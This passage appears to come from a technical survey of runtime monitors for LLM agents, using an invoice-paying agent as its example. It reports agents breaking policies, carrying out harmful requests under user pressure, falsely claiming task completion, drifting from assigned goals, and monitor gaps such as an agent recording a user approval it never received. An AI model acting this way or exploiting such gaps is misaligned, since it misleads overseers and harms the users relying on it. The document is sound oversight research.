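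□(*approve* → ○(*pay* ∨ ○(*pay* ∨ ○*pay*))).

Each step without a payment removes one layer of the obligation, and after the third such step the formula is False. An approval followed by three steps without a payment now leads to "violated", whatever came before.

Steps are a poor measure of time, though. An agent could use up a three-step deadline by querying the ledger three times in a minute, while in a quiet period three steps might take a week. Ferrando points out that discarding irrelevant events also affects a limit measured in steps, because it makes an old approval look more recent. A deadline in working days avoids both problems. It requires timestamps, and also a timer, because a monitor that runs only when an event arrives won't detect a deadline that passes between events.

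If the agent works in sessions, the end of the session can serve as the deadline. ContrAgent, the system described in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, uses a version of LTL for finite traces. When a session is about to end, ContrAgent messages the agent about any unmet obligations, and those still unmet at the end count as failures. This suits an agent that processes a daily batch of invoices better than one that runs for months.

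### Progression or an automaton

The more common way to build an LTL monitor is to compile the formula into an *automaton* (a finite state machine) before the run starts. The machine's current state determines the verdict. Processing each event takes very little computation, but compiling a complicated formula can produce an enormous machine, and changing a rule means recompiling it.

Progression needs no compilation, so a company can add or remove a rule while the agent is running. The remaining formula is also readable. If it contains ◇*pay*, the monitor can tell the agent that invoice 6 still needs paying.

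However, progression can miss a final verdict. Suppose invoice 6 is approved and the finance director then forbids all further payments. The combined formula contains ◇*pay* ∧ □¬*pay*, which no continuation can satisfy. But the rewriting rules leave it unchanged as long as nobody pays, so the verdict stays at "not yet decided". An automaton for the combined formula would report a violation immediately.

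Alamdari and colleagues cite the view that such cases are rare in real specifications. That is plausible for one carefully written rule but less so for dozens of rules from different departments. If the monitor progresses each rule separately, it won't detect a conflict between rules. ContrAgent also uses progression during a run, but it first checks the whole set of rules for conflicts and lists the smallest groups of rules that can't all hold together. This seems better for an accounts office.

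### Language models for labels, logic for patterns

Alamdari and colleagues' monitor, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), applies progression to labels from a language model or another labelling function. The proof that its final verdicts are correct assumes perfect labels. TRAC also stores a *witness*, a list of the steps that changed the formula. For the approval rule above, the witness contains only the 9:20 approval.

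One version restarts each rule after a final verdict to count repeated violations, but this can cause false alarms. In the four-step trace, the approval rule is satisfied at 9:20 and restarts as ¬*pay* W *approve*, so the proper payment at 10:04 counts as a violation. A safer formula is □(*pay* → *approved*), where the labelling function tracks whether the approval still stands. This formula never reaches a final verdict of satisfied, so it restarts only after a violation, and restarting doesn't erase the approval.

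To find out whether the logic is worth having, Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with language models that judged whole logs by themselves. They used three simulated environments:

- In a truck-logistics puzzle, agents delivered 20 packages under rules such as "deliver package 3 before package 2".
- In a text-based kitchen, one rule allowed agents to take the knife only if they cut something within the next four steps.
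- In a text-based science laboratory, agents had to measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box.

The agents' prompts stated the rules, but the agents sometimes broke them. The researchers scored each method over 40 runs using F1, which combines the share of reported verdicts that were right with the share of true verdicts that the method found. Some judges received only the log and the rules in English. Others also received examples of compliance and violation, and a third group received all of this plus the true facts at every step.

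TRAC with a language model as labeller scored highest in all three environments. Even small models used as labellers did better than the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges the true facts didn't reliably help, which suggests that they had more trouble following the pattern of events than recognising individual events.

The comparison somewhat favours TRAC because the correct answers came from running TRAC with perfect labels. TRAC could therefore lose points only through labelling errors, while a judge also lost points whenever it interpreted an English rule differently from TRAC or assigned a violation to a different step.

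A second experiment avoids this problem. Alamdari and colleagues generated random traces whose steps described scenes such as a red oval with the number 19 next to a deer. The models had to decide whether event *A* occurred and event *B* occurred at a later step, written ◇(*A* ∧ ○◇*B*). Half the traces satisfied the rule, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The distance between *A* and *B* ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models became less accurate at about 10 steps and did little better than guessing at longer distances. Frontier models handled this rule well, but their accuracy also fell with distance on a more complex rule with 16 alternative sequences of events. Accuracy fell similarly as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20 and as each step described more objects. Stating the rules more precisely, or adding the LTL formula, didn't reliably help.

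Longer distances also meant longer traces, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The models also had no tools. A judge that could write and run a short program would probably do much better, but that program would itself be a monitor. Hundreds of emails may separate an invoice's approval from its payment, and checking the rule with exact logic takes little computation and doesn't become less accurate with distance.

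### Predicting violations and stepping in

TRAC can also estimate whether the agent is about to break a rule. At each step, it samples several possible continuations from the agent's language model, labels them and progresses the rules through them. The share that ends in a violation is the estimated risk. In the experiments TRAC looked three steps ahead, and when the risk passed a threshold it used one of three interventions:

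- *Resampling:* generate five candidate actions and take the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- *Prompting:* add the rest of the rule to the prompt in plain English and instruct the model to double-check that it complies.
- *Switching:* take the next action from a copy of the model whose prompt contains the rules but not the task.

Alamdari and colleagues tested each method in 40 runs per environment. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of the three interventions reduced the violation rate without a significant loss in task performance. This doesn't show that any one intervention works in every case, so a company would need to test which one suits its own agent. Even if the interventions had no effect, at least one would beat the baseline by chance about three times in four, so the consistency across all the combinations is better evidence than any single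 result.

Unlike ProbGuard, which learns its probabilities from recorded runs, TRAC samples from the agent's current model, so its predictions change when the company replaces the model. But the method takes a lot of computation, since ten samples of three steps each would add 30 model calls before every action. The sampled steps also contain no new input from the environment, so TRAC can't predict violations that depend on what the bank or a colleague does next.

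### Why a final verdict is awkward for blocking

A final verdict is useful in an audit, but it can cause problems when the monitor also blocks actions. Suppose the rule is "the agent never requests an unapproved payment", and the monitor blocks an unapproved request. The request has still permanently violated the rule, so a monitor that blocks whenever a rule is violated will also block every later payment, including approved ones.

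Ferrando solves this by keeping the attempt in the audit record but having the blocking monitor decide whether to permit the current payment based on the payments that have gone through. ContrAgent does something similar by removing a rejected call from the trace it monitors. Ferrando also proves that blocking keeps all completed actions within the rules, provided that every action passes through the monitor, that checks and actions happen one at a time, and that an action stays blocked if the check fails or rejects it. If the monitor checks two simultaneous requests to pay invoice 7 before either payment completes, both can pass.

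### Checking a call before the agent finishes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which checks rules while the language model is generating a tool call. Its rule language includes *Before*, *After* and *Seq* (one call followed by another). A rule can also refer to arguments, earlier results and data held by the tools. For example, a rule can require the agent to request approval for invoice *i* and receive the result "approved" before it pays that invoice.

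When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic. A solver then determines whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and generates another. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can keep the text before the function name and regenerate from there. With a model behind an API, it has to prompt the model again. If Agent-C still finds no acceptable call after a set number of attempts, it records an error instead of acting.

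Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C lets through leaves the agent at least one way to comply with the rules. This guarantee is strong for the approval rule, because nothing the agent does later can make an unapproved payment comply. It is much weaker for the payment rule, since a payment could always come later. If the agent tries to stop while an obligation is outstanding, Agent-C ends the session with an error, but it can't force the agent to pay. The proof also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. This assumption could fail in the accounts office, where a manager could withdraw an approval between the check and the payment.

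In AgentSpec, a system by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, each rule consists of a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent calls "pay" and the amount is over $10,000, the system prompts a person for permission. Such rules are easy to write and read. But AgentSpec has no operators for time, so the engineer has to program a condition for any earlier event that matters.

### What the 100% refers to

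Kamath and colleagues report that Agent-C achieved 100% conformance in every test. They used τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark with simulated users, which has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each set of tasks comes with a written policy, such as "confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else". They encoded these policies in Agent-C's language and, for comparison, in AgentSpec's.

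| Model | Tasks | No enforcement | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% | 79.3% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% | Not tested | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | Not tested | 100% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% | Not tested | 100% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | Not tested | 100% |

Conformance was also 100% in each part on 17 adversarial tasks, in which the simulated user pressed the agent to break the policy. Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of the adversarial retail tasks. Conforming to the policy does not guarantee that the agent completes the task. With Agent-C, the same model completed 80.5% of the ordinary retail tasks and 43.5% of the airline tasks.

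The 100% refers to the policies as the researchers encoded them. Agent-C enforces that encoding even if a rule is missing or wrong. If the same encoding also determines the score, the design nearly guarantees 100%. The figure would then show that the software works as intended, but not that the agents fully followed the written policies.

Some policies require the agent to get the user's explicit confirmation before it changes anything. To check this, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that records the user's approval. Since the agent calls this tool itself, the record shows only that the agent claimed the user agreed. An invoice agent could record an approval for invoice 7 that the user never gave, then pay the invoice and still pass the check. The approval should come from a system that the agent can't write to.

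Agent-C can't check some other rules because its trace contains only tool calls. For example, all three policies in τ²-bench, a later benchmark of the same kind, forbid the agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* reports that Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97% to 99% of the runs in which it completed its task.

The comparison with AgentSpec also needs some caution because Agent-C's developers wrote the AgentSpec rules, and the gap may partly reflect how well they encoded the policies. The comparison with unprotected agents is more convincing. Even capable models with the policy in their prompts broke it in about 30% of airline tasks, and a solver can prevent this for rules that engineers can write down exactly. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

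### Choosing a formalism

LTL with simple facts is enough for the approval rule, but other rules need something more:

| Formalism | Invoice rule | Limit of simpler methods |
|---|---|---|
| Past-time logic | Pay invoice 7 only if a manager has approved it and nobody has withdrawn the approval since | A check on the payment call alone ignores earlier events |
| Metric logic | Pay invoice 7 only if the approval is at most 24 hours old | Ordinary temporal operators count steps, not hours |
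| First-order logic | For any invoice, pay only the amount and account named in its own approval | Simple facts would need a separate name for every combination |
| Probabilistic rules | Don't retry a payment if the chance of a duplicate is above 5% | True-or-false facts can't express uncertainty |
| Contracts | If nobody else pays invoices, the agent pays none twice, and the monitor reports which side failed | An ordinary rule doesn't separate the agent's faults from other people's |

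Past-time logic is a convenience, because LTL can express the same rules with future-time operators. The withdrawal rule becomes (¬*pay* W *approve*) ∧ □(*withdraw* → (¬*pay* W *approve*)). The past-time version is closer to the English, and it gives a yes or no for each payment as it comes up, which is necessary for a monitor that blocks payments.

Engineers can also avoid a more powerful logic by moving some of the checks into the labelling function. Ordinary code could calculate whether an approval is less than 24 hours old and pass the logic a single fact, *fresh*. ContrAgent handles amounts and counts this way. In one example, it blocks a $50 refund because the limit is $42, while the temporal part of the rule only requires approval before the refund. But someone reading the formula won't see the part of the rule that is in code.

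Kekatos and colleagues write rules that combine first-order logic with time limits. Their simulated agent arranges medical evacuations, and it may share a casualty's record only if someone has authorised its release to that recipient within a set period. They checked such rules with the MonPoly monitor, which gave the same results as their own monitor at every step.

They also describe a type of rule that this logic can't express in general. Suppose the company mustn't pay any supplier that a blocked firm owns, either directly or through a chain of other firms. A formula can cover chains of two or three firms, but no single formula can cover chains of every length when ownership changes during the run. Kekatos and colleagues face an equivalent problem in checking whether a record could reach a forbidden computer through a chain of open connections, and they handle it with a separate graph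 search.

Probabilistic rules need a belief state or a learned model such as ProbGuard's. They are useful when a payment has timed out, but unnecessary when the bank has confirmed what happened.

Contracts divide a rule into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. ContrAgent tracks both. The contract fails if the agent breaks its guarantee while the assumption can still hold. Once the assumption has permanently failed, the guarantee no longer applies.

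For invoice 7, the colleague's payment at 10:02 breaks the assumption that nobody else pays invoices. The contract then correctly places the fault outside the agent, but it no longer forbids the agent's second payment. ContrAgent can also withhold incoming data that violates an assumption, which here could hide the colleague's payment from the agent. A company that uses contracts to assign fault should therefore also have an unconditional rule against paying twice.

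ContrAgent did well on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven fields. Without enforcement, agents correctly refused 32% of the requests that the procedures forbid. With the procedures in the prompt they refused 94%, and with contracts 98%. With a weaker model, the rate fell to 45% for prompting but stayed at 98% for contracts. Two of ContrAgent's three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for it. The benchmark supplies its procedures in a structured form, so the results are weak evidence of how well contracts capture a policy written in ordinary prose.

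The facts available to a rule can matter more than the logic. The five general approval rules had missed most of the unsafe records in R-Judge. ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of its alarms were correct. Its contracts could match patterns in the text of messages and results, and they came from the benchmark's own list of risks. This probably explains much of the improvement, but also means unfamiliar risks would be harder to catch.

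An agent's rules don't all have to be written in one formalism. Ferrando connects several monitors to one agent and converts each monitor's output to permit, reject, inconclusive or error. In his example, an agent repairs a computer system and sends a report to an outside party. A temporal monitor requires an approval and a recent backup before the repair, and a monitor written in ordinary code checks the report's content and destination. Removing either monitor left some of the requirements unchecked.

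Similarly, Kekatos and colleagues found in simulations that checking location, timing and text together stopped every attack without a false alarm, while using only one or two of these checks let a substantial share through. They designed the scenarios around violations that span several kinds of evidence, so combining the checks may help less in other scenarios.

For the invoice agent, first-order past-time rules with time limits are probably the best starting point. They cover approvals, withdrawals, amounts and duplicates, and can be checked before each payment. The payment rule needs a separate deadline with a timer, and timed-out payments need a limit on the estimated risk. Ordinary code or a classifier can check the text of emails, as long as a failure in that check holds the payment.

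## Checking goals and progress

An agent can follow every rule and still pursue the wrong goal or make no progress. If the invoice agent spends the morning querying the ledger and pays no invoices, it doesn't break the rules against paying twice or paying without approval, so a monitor that checks those rules finds no violation. The problem will become clear when the payment deadline passes, but by then the payments are late. To find it sooner, the monitor has to check which goal the agent is pursuing and how much progress it has made.

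### Assigned, stated and inferred goals

The *assigned goal* is what the company instructs the agent to do. The *stated goal* is what the agent writes when it describes its aim, and the *inferred goal* is the one that best explains its actions. Suppose the agent is instructed to pay the approved invoices and writes the same goal in its plan, but has just paid two invoices that nobody approved. Its actions suggest that it is trying to pay every invoice in the queue, and a monitor that compared only the plan with the instruction would miss this.

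The assigned goal can also change during a run. *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, delivers new instructions as the agent reaches certain stages of a task. If the finance director tells the invoice agent at noon to stop paying one supplier, a monitor that has only the morning's instruction will mistake the agent's compliance for drift from its goal. The monitor should store every instruction with its time and sender, and update the assigned goal only if the sender has the authority to change it.

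Most assigned goals combine something to achieve with something to maintain. *Self-checking Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2012) describes an *achievement goal* as reaching a desirable state and a *maintenance goal* as avoiding undesirable ones. The payment rule expresses an achievement goal, so it needed a deadline, while the ban on duplicate payments expresses a maintenance goal. Costantini's temporal logic can attach a time interval to either kind. The agent checks the resulting conditions at a set frequency and can start a repair when one fails.

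The two kinds of goal can conflict, and pressure to finish makes the conflict worse. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents operations tasks that they could not complete without breaking a documented constraint. Across four models, making the agents more persistent raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3%. The rate stayed high when the simulated user was silent, agreed with everything or expressed trust in the agent. It returned to roughly its original level only when the user questioned the basis of each action before allowing the next. A prompt such as "don't stop until every invoice is dealt with" could have the same effect in an accounts office. The monitor should therefore report the two kinds of goal separately, because a single score could obscure one unapproved payment among seven correct ones.

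### Measuring progress with landmarks

The share of approved invoices that the company has paid is an accurate measure of progress, but it stays at zero until the first payment. *Landmarks*, which are facts that must become true on every route to the goal, give a finer measure. For example, the agent must have the supplier's account number before it can pay an invoice. A ledger query isn't a landmark, because the agent can pay without making one.

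Software can find landmarks in an action model by removing every action that makes a fact true and checking whether the goal is still reachable. If it isn't, the fact is a landmark. An exact check can be as hard as planning, so planners usually ignore the delete lists, the facts that each action makes false, which makes the check fast. Every landmark found this way is a real one, but the check may miss some.

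Which facts count as landmarks depends on whose actions the model includes. In the earlier model of the accounts office, removing "manager approves *i*" makes it impossible for the agent to pay invoice *i*, but a colleague can still pay it by hand. Approval is therefore a landmark for the agent paying the invoice, but not for the invoice being paid. After the colleague pays invoice 7 at 10:02, a monitor that waited for the agent to get approval and submit a payment would wait forever. As with plan repair, the monitor should first check whether the goal already holds, then drop any landmarks that no longer matter.

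An office also shouldn't need new landmarks for every batch of invoices. *Revisiting Landmarks* (2025) describes a landmark graph for delivering packages, with four stages for one package and a loop back to the start for the next. A queue of invoices has the same structure, so one graph could cover ten invoices or a hundred.

If there is no action model, a language model can propose milestones. These serve the same purpose, but the agent may be able to reach the goal without passing through all of them. *CURA* (2026), a system for agents that operate computers, instructs its planner to describe each milestone as a state of the world and leave the steps to the agent. *DynaRev* adds that a milestone must follow from the agent's existing instructions and must not require a particular result. For example, "the agent has looked for approvals granted since lunch" should count as reached even if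 there were none.

The percentage of landmarks reached can differ from the percentage of work completed. Suppose the batch has seven invoices, each with three landmarks: approval, account number and accepted payment. If the agent has all seven approvals, five account numbers and three accepted payments, it has reached 15 of 21 landmarks, or 71%, but only 43% of the payments have gone through.

The count can rise while the goal becomes impossible. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) notes that pursuing landmarks one at a time can lead a planner into states that block later ones. If the company's account holds just enough for seven approved invoices and the agent pays an unapproved one, the next few payments will still go through, but the last one will not. A monitor can detect this early by checking after each payment whether the goal is still reachable.

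### Detecting a stall

The simplest sign of a stall is that the agent has taken many steps without reaching a new landmark. A company can use recorded runs to decide how many steps are too many. If 99% of the gaps between landmarks in successful runs last fewer than 12 steps, a gap of 12 steps is a reasonable trigger for a closer look.

Repeated calls give an earlier warning. In an example from *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, an agent's first search identified the actress it needed for its answer, but the agent searched for the same film three more times before moving on. A monitor can flag a call whose tool, arguments and result all match an earlier call if no relevant fact has changed in between.

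These checks can run without a language model. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a system that represents the agent's steps as a compact structure and uses deterministic algorithms to search it for signs of drift. The check runs after the agent chooses an action but before it carries the action out. The system consults a language model for advice only if the check finds a problem. The paper argues that a language model acting as judge can give inconsistent verdicts, which adds a second source of randomness to an agent that is already unpredictable.

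A monitor also has to tell whether an agent is stalled or waiting for someone. If the last invoice needs approval from a manager who is at lunch, the agent should do nothing. The monitor can record that the next landmark depends on the manager and set a reminder for the manager instead of raising an alarm about the agent.

### Asking the agent how far it has got

Many agent frameworks let the model decide whether to continue or stop, which assumes that it can report its own progress. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested this assumption on τ²-bench. They required agents to end every message to the customer with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. They determined the correct label by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment. Replaying couldn't distinguish "still gathering information" from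 "ready to act", because the agent hasn't changed anything at either stage, so they accepted either label until the first change.

| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 90.6–99.4% | 5.8–11.5% | 87.3–88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra don't count a formatting error that would have made many or all of their reports invalid. Among the models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the readable mid-task errors were reports of a stage the agent had already left. An invoice agent with this weakness could report that it was ready to start after it had already paid four invoices. GPT-6 Astra had the opposite problem, often reporting unfinished work after the task was complete.

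Some of these errors probably reflect how the models interpreted the labels. In some tasks, the correct ending is to transfer the customer to a human. The benchmark counts these tasks as completed even though the customer's problem is unresolved, so "completed" is a strange label to choose. Clearer labels might help with these errors, but premature reports of completion are more dangerous. In one run, the agent had to restore a connection to at least 200 Mbps, but it declared the task done after measuring 27.5 Mbps, and the framework stopped.

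Other systems keep the progress record outside the agent's control. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) keeps it separate from the work and adds only facts that an independent check has verified in the environment. The progress monitor in *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026) is a language model that may advance to the next step only if it can quote an observation word for word as evidence. If the step names a particular object, the quotation has to match its identifier, so evidence about invoice 6 can't count towards invoice 7. This prevents the monitor from inventing progress, but it can still misjudge progress if it quotes an outdated ledger.

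### Checking a claim of completion

Agents often claim success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench. The agent claimed to have completed the task in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but only 3% of failed telecom runs. In telecom, the simulated customer can check and change the device too, so an independent check may discourage false claims. But telecom is only one domain, and its tasks differ from the others in other ways too.

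Language models were poor at detecting agents' false claims of success from transcripts. Advani measured detection by the probability that a detector rates a random false claim of success as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing gives 0.5. None of the five judge models exceeded 0.65 under any set of instructions, even with the full task specification. Confident wording made them more likely to accept a claim. A classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training data. It could help a company decide which runs to audit, but it detects wording typical of false claims and can't establish whether, for example, a payment went through.

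Judges seem to do better when they examine the environment instead of the agent's account. *RUIBench* (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on robot control. They claimed completion in 82.1% and 70.9% of their failed episodes, respectively, mostly without looking again. A fresh judge that saw only the final images the agents had received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, so the agents often had the evidence but didn't use it. Automatically retrying failed actions reduced the share of failures that ended in a completion claim from 87.5% to 75.0%, but didn't improve task success.

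*StateAct* (2026) builds this kind of check into an agent that operates a computer. When the agent tries to finish, a separate checker receives only the original instruction and read-only access to the machine, without the agent's messages, plan or reasons for finishing. The checker has to find the file or database that the instruction refers to, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. If the work is incomplete, the agent goes back to finish it, up to three times.

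For the invoice agent, this check can be ordinary code. When the agent reports that it is done, the monitor rebuilds the set of approved invoices from the current approval log, counts each invoice's payments at the bank and tests the goal condition. It rebuilds the set because a list the agent made earlier in the run could miss a late approval.

An agent can make a mistake and still reach the correct final state. If it pays an unapproved invoice and the bank reverses the payment, the final balance is still right. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in changing environments, therefore compares each action that changes the environment with a reference sequence of actions, which is equivalent to comparing the state after every change. A company has no reference sequence for a live run, but it can check the final state and also check each payment against its existing rules.

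### Inferring a goal from actions

Checks on the environment reveal that something is wrong, but not which goal the agent is pursuing. *Inverse planning* estimates this by calculating how likely the agent's actions would be under each possible goal. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed it as a model of how people understand each other in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). They compared its estimates with people's judgements about a figure moving through a simple maze. For a goal *g* and actions *a*ₜ taken in states *s*ₜ, Bayes' rule gives

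*P*(*g* | actions) ∝ *P*(*g*) × ∏ₜ *P*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *g*),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A planner supplies the last term. It calculates the value *Q* of each action for reaching the goal, and the model assumes that better actions are more likely:

*P*(*a* | *s*, *g*) ∝ exp(β *Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*)).

If β is large, the agent almost always picks the best action. If β is zero, it chooses at random.

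Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner showed in 2010 how to do this with an ordinary planning program and an action model. For each goal, the planner finds the shortest plan that includes the observed actions and the shortest plan that doesn't. If including them makes the plan Δ steps longer, their likelihood under that goal is 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)). With β = 1, actions that add two steps have a likelihood of 0.12, which is evidence against the goal, while actions that save two steps have a likelihood of 0.88.

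For the invoice agent, the monitor can estimate the likelihoods from recorded runs. Suppose it considers two goals, "pay approved invoices", with a prior probability of 0.95, and "empty the queue", with a prior of 0.05. A payment goes to an unapproved invoice with probability 0.02 under "pay approved invoices" and 0.5 under "empty the queue". After one unapproved payment, the probability of "empty the queue" is

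(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.025 / 0.044 ≈ 0.57.

After two, it is

(0.05 × 0.5²) / (0.05 × 0.5² + 0.95 × 0.02²) = 0.0125 / 0.01288 ≈ 0.97.

The second result depends on the two payments being independent under each goal. If one misread email caused both, the probability should stay closer to 0.57.

The calculation also assumes that the goal never changes, which is a poor assumption for detecting drift. Suppose the agent pays seven approved invoices before the two unapproved ones. Each approved payment lowers the probability that the goal is "empty the queue", so that probability reaches only 1% after the first unapproved payment and 23% after the second. If the model allows a 1% chance before each payment that the agent switches from "pay approved invoices" to "empty the queue", the figures become 35% and 93%. A monitor for drift should allow for such switches, or a long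 period of good behaviour will delay its alarm.

### When a false belief looks like a different goal

The agent may have paid both invoices while still trying to pay only approved ones, for example because it believed that every invoice in the queue had already been approved. Suppose this false belief has a prior of 0.05, which leaves 0.90 for the right goal with true beliefs. An agent with this belief pays whatever comes next, so its payments have the same probabilities as those of an agent trying to empty the queue.

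| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance that a payment is unapproved | After two unapproved payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right goal, true beliefs | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Right goal, false belief about approval | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Empty the queue | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Seeing more payments can't help the monitor tell whether the agent has a false belief or a changed goal. Each payment multiplies the probabilities of both explanations by the same factor, so their ratio stays at its prior value. If the monitor's designers considered a false belief four times as likely as a changed goal, it is still four times as likely after a thousand payments.

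Actions that gather information can separate an agent's beliefs from its goals. In a 2011 study, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed people an animated student choosing among food trucks. In one scenario, the student walks past a truck he can see, looks around the corner, finds a different truck there and returns to the first. The natural explanation is that he wanted a third truck and thought it might be around the corner. His final choice alone would suggest that he preferred the truck where he ended up.

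The monitor can create such evidence by correcting the agent, for example by blocking its next unapproved payment and showing it the approval log. Suppose an agent with the right goal would then try to pay another unapproved invoice 2% of the time, and an agent whose goal is to empty the queue would do so 50% of the time. If the agent tries to pay one, the probability that its goal is to empty the queue rises from 49% to 96%. If it pays an approved invoice instead, the probability falls only to 33%, because an agent emptying the queue would also do that half the time. The monitor would need to see several approved payments before it could confidently attribute the earlier unapproved ones to a false belief.

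### Goal drift in a stock-trading simulation

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, May 2025) reports the first systematic experiments on goal drift in language-model agents. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. In one setting, emails and news articles pushed the agent towards a competing goal, such as profit, without directly instructing it to change. In another, the agent had to pursue the competing goal for a time and then return to its main one.

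Arike and colleagues measured two kinds of drift. For *drift through action*, they calculated the share of available money that the agent invested in line with its goal, and subtracted it from the same share in a run without pressure. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the drift is 0.2. *Drift through inaction* is how much of the portfolio remains in stocks that the agent should have sold after returning to its main goal.

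All four models drifted to some extent. Under pressure, with a prompt that simply stated the goal, drift through action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more forceful prompt greatly reduced it. Returning to the original goal after a temporary one was harder, even with the forceful prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps on the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs and only slight drift through inaction, even after 64 steps.

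Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action, and monitors that only check each action as it happens can miss it. For example, after the finance director stops payments to a supplier, an invoice agent might make no new payments to that supplier but fail to cancel one it had already scheduled. To detect this, the monitor needs a list of actions that the new instruction requires, with a deadline for each.

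The drift seems to come from agents' tendency to continue patterns in their own history, not from the distance between the instruction and the current step. When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, most models drifted much less. When they filled the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of examples. However, most of the correlations supporting the pattern explanation weren't statistically significant.

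Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiments with newer models in March 2026. They used a simpler measure,

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*S* − *M*) / *T*,

where *S* is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal, *M* the money in stocks that don't, and *T* the total budget. It is 0 when all the money fits the goal and 1 when none does, and it can return to 0 if the agent corrects itself.

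When pushed directly towards lower emissions, every model except GPT-4o mini, the one older model in the comparison, kept to its profit goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered. In a harder test, where GPT-4o mini had first spent 32 steps on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, another case of drift through inaction.

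These results also show a limit of monitoring agents' stated goals. Arike and colleagues had found that agents' descriptions of their goals at the end of a run closely matched their measured drift. In the newer experiments, several agents could state the correct goal but didn't fully follow it, so a monitor that checked only the stated goal would have missed the problem.

How often a model obeyed instructions in a short test was also a poor predictor of whether it would inherit drift. When a user message contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini, but it was among the most likely to inherit drift. Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini followed its goal consistently only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held.

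Inherited drift depended strongly on the task. In a second simulation, agents had to rank emergency patients by insurance status while under pressure to use medical need instead. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B kept notable drift. In the stock simulation, the takeover test under pressure relied on a single GPT-4o mini run, so the exact ranking of models may not hold elsewhere. A company that replaces an agent partway through a batch can easily reduce the risk by giving the new agent the assigned goal and a verified list of payments instead of the old agent's full history.

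### Losing the goal or what it refers to

Drift scores don't show what kind of failure caused the drift. An agent that pays invoices might stop trying to pay approved ones, or it might still intend to pay "the approved invoice from the printing company" but pick the wrong one of that company's two invoices. Repeating the goal could help in the first case, but the second requires tying the goal to an invoice number.

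In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (August 2026), Arjmandi tried to separate these failures in agents that play ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games. He calls losing the goal *commitment drift* and losing track of the object it concerns *binding drift*. Ordinary code stores the current plan and keeps each goal linked to its object, and he can switch off either function. When he removed the stored plan, the rate at which the agent abandoned its plan rose from 0.00 to 1.00, while binding errors stayed at 0.00. When he removed the links shown to the model, neither score changed.

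This supports the distinction less than it first appears. When the stored plan was turned off, the system still worked out the plan it would have made but didn't show it to the agent. The agent then scored 1.00 for failing to follow a plan it had never seen, so the result follows partly from the design. Binding errors couldn't appear because code, not the language model, determined which object each action hit. The main result comes from three runs per setting on one game, and the score was undefined in one of the runs without the stored plan. The agents completed no levels in any of the 52 runs.

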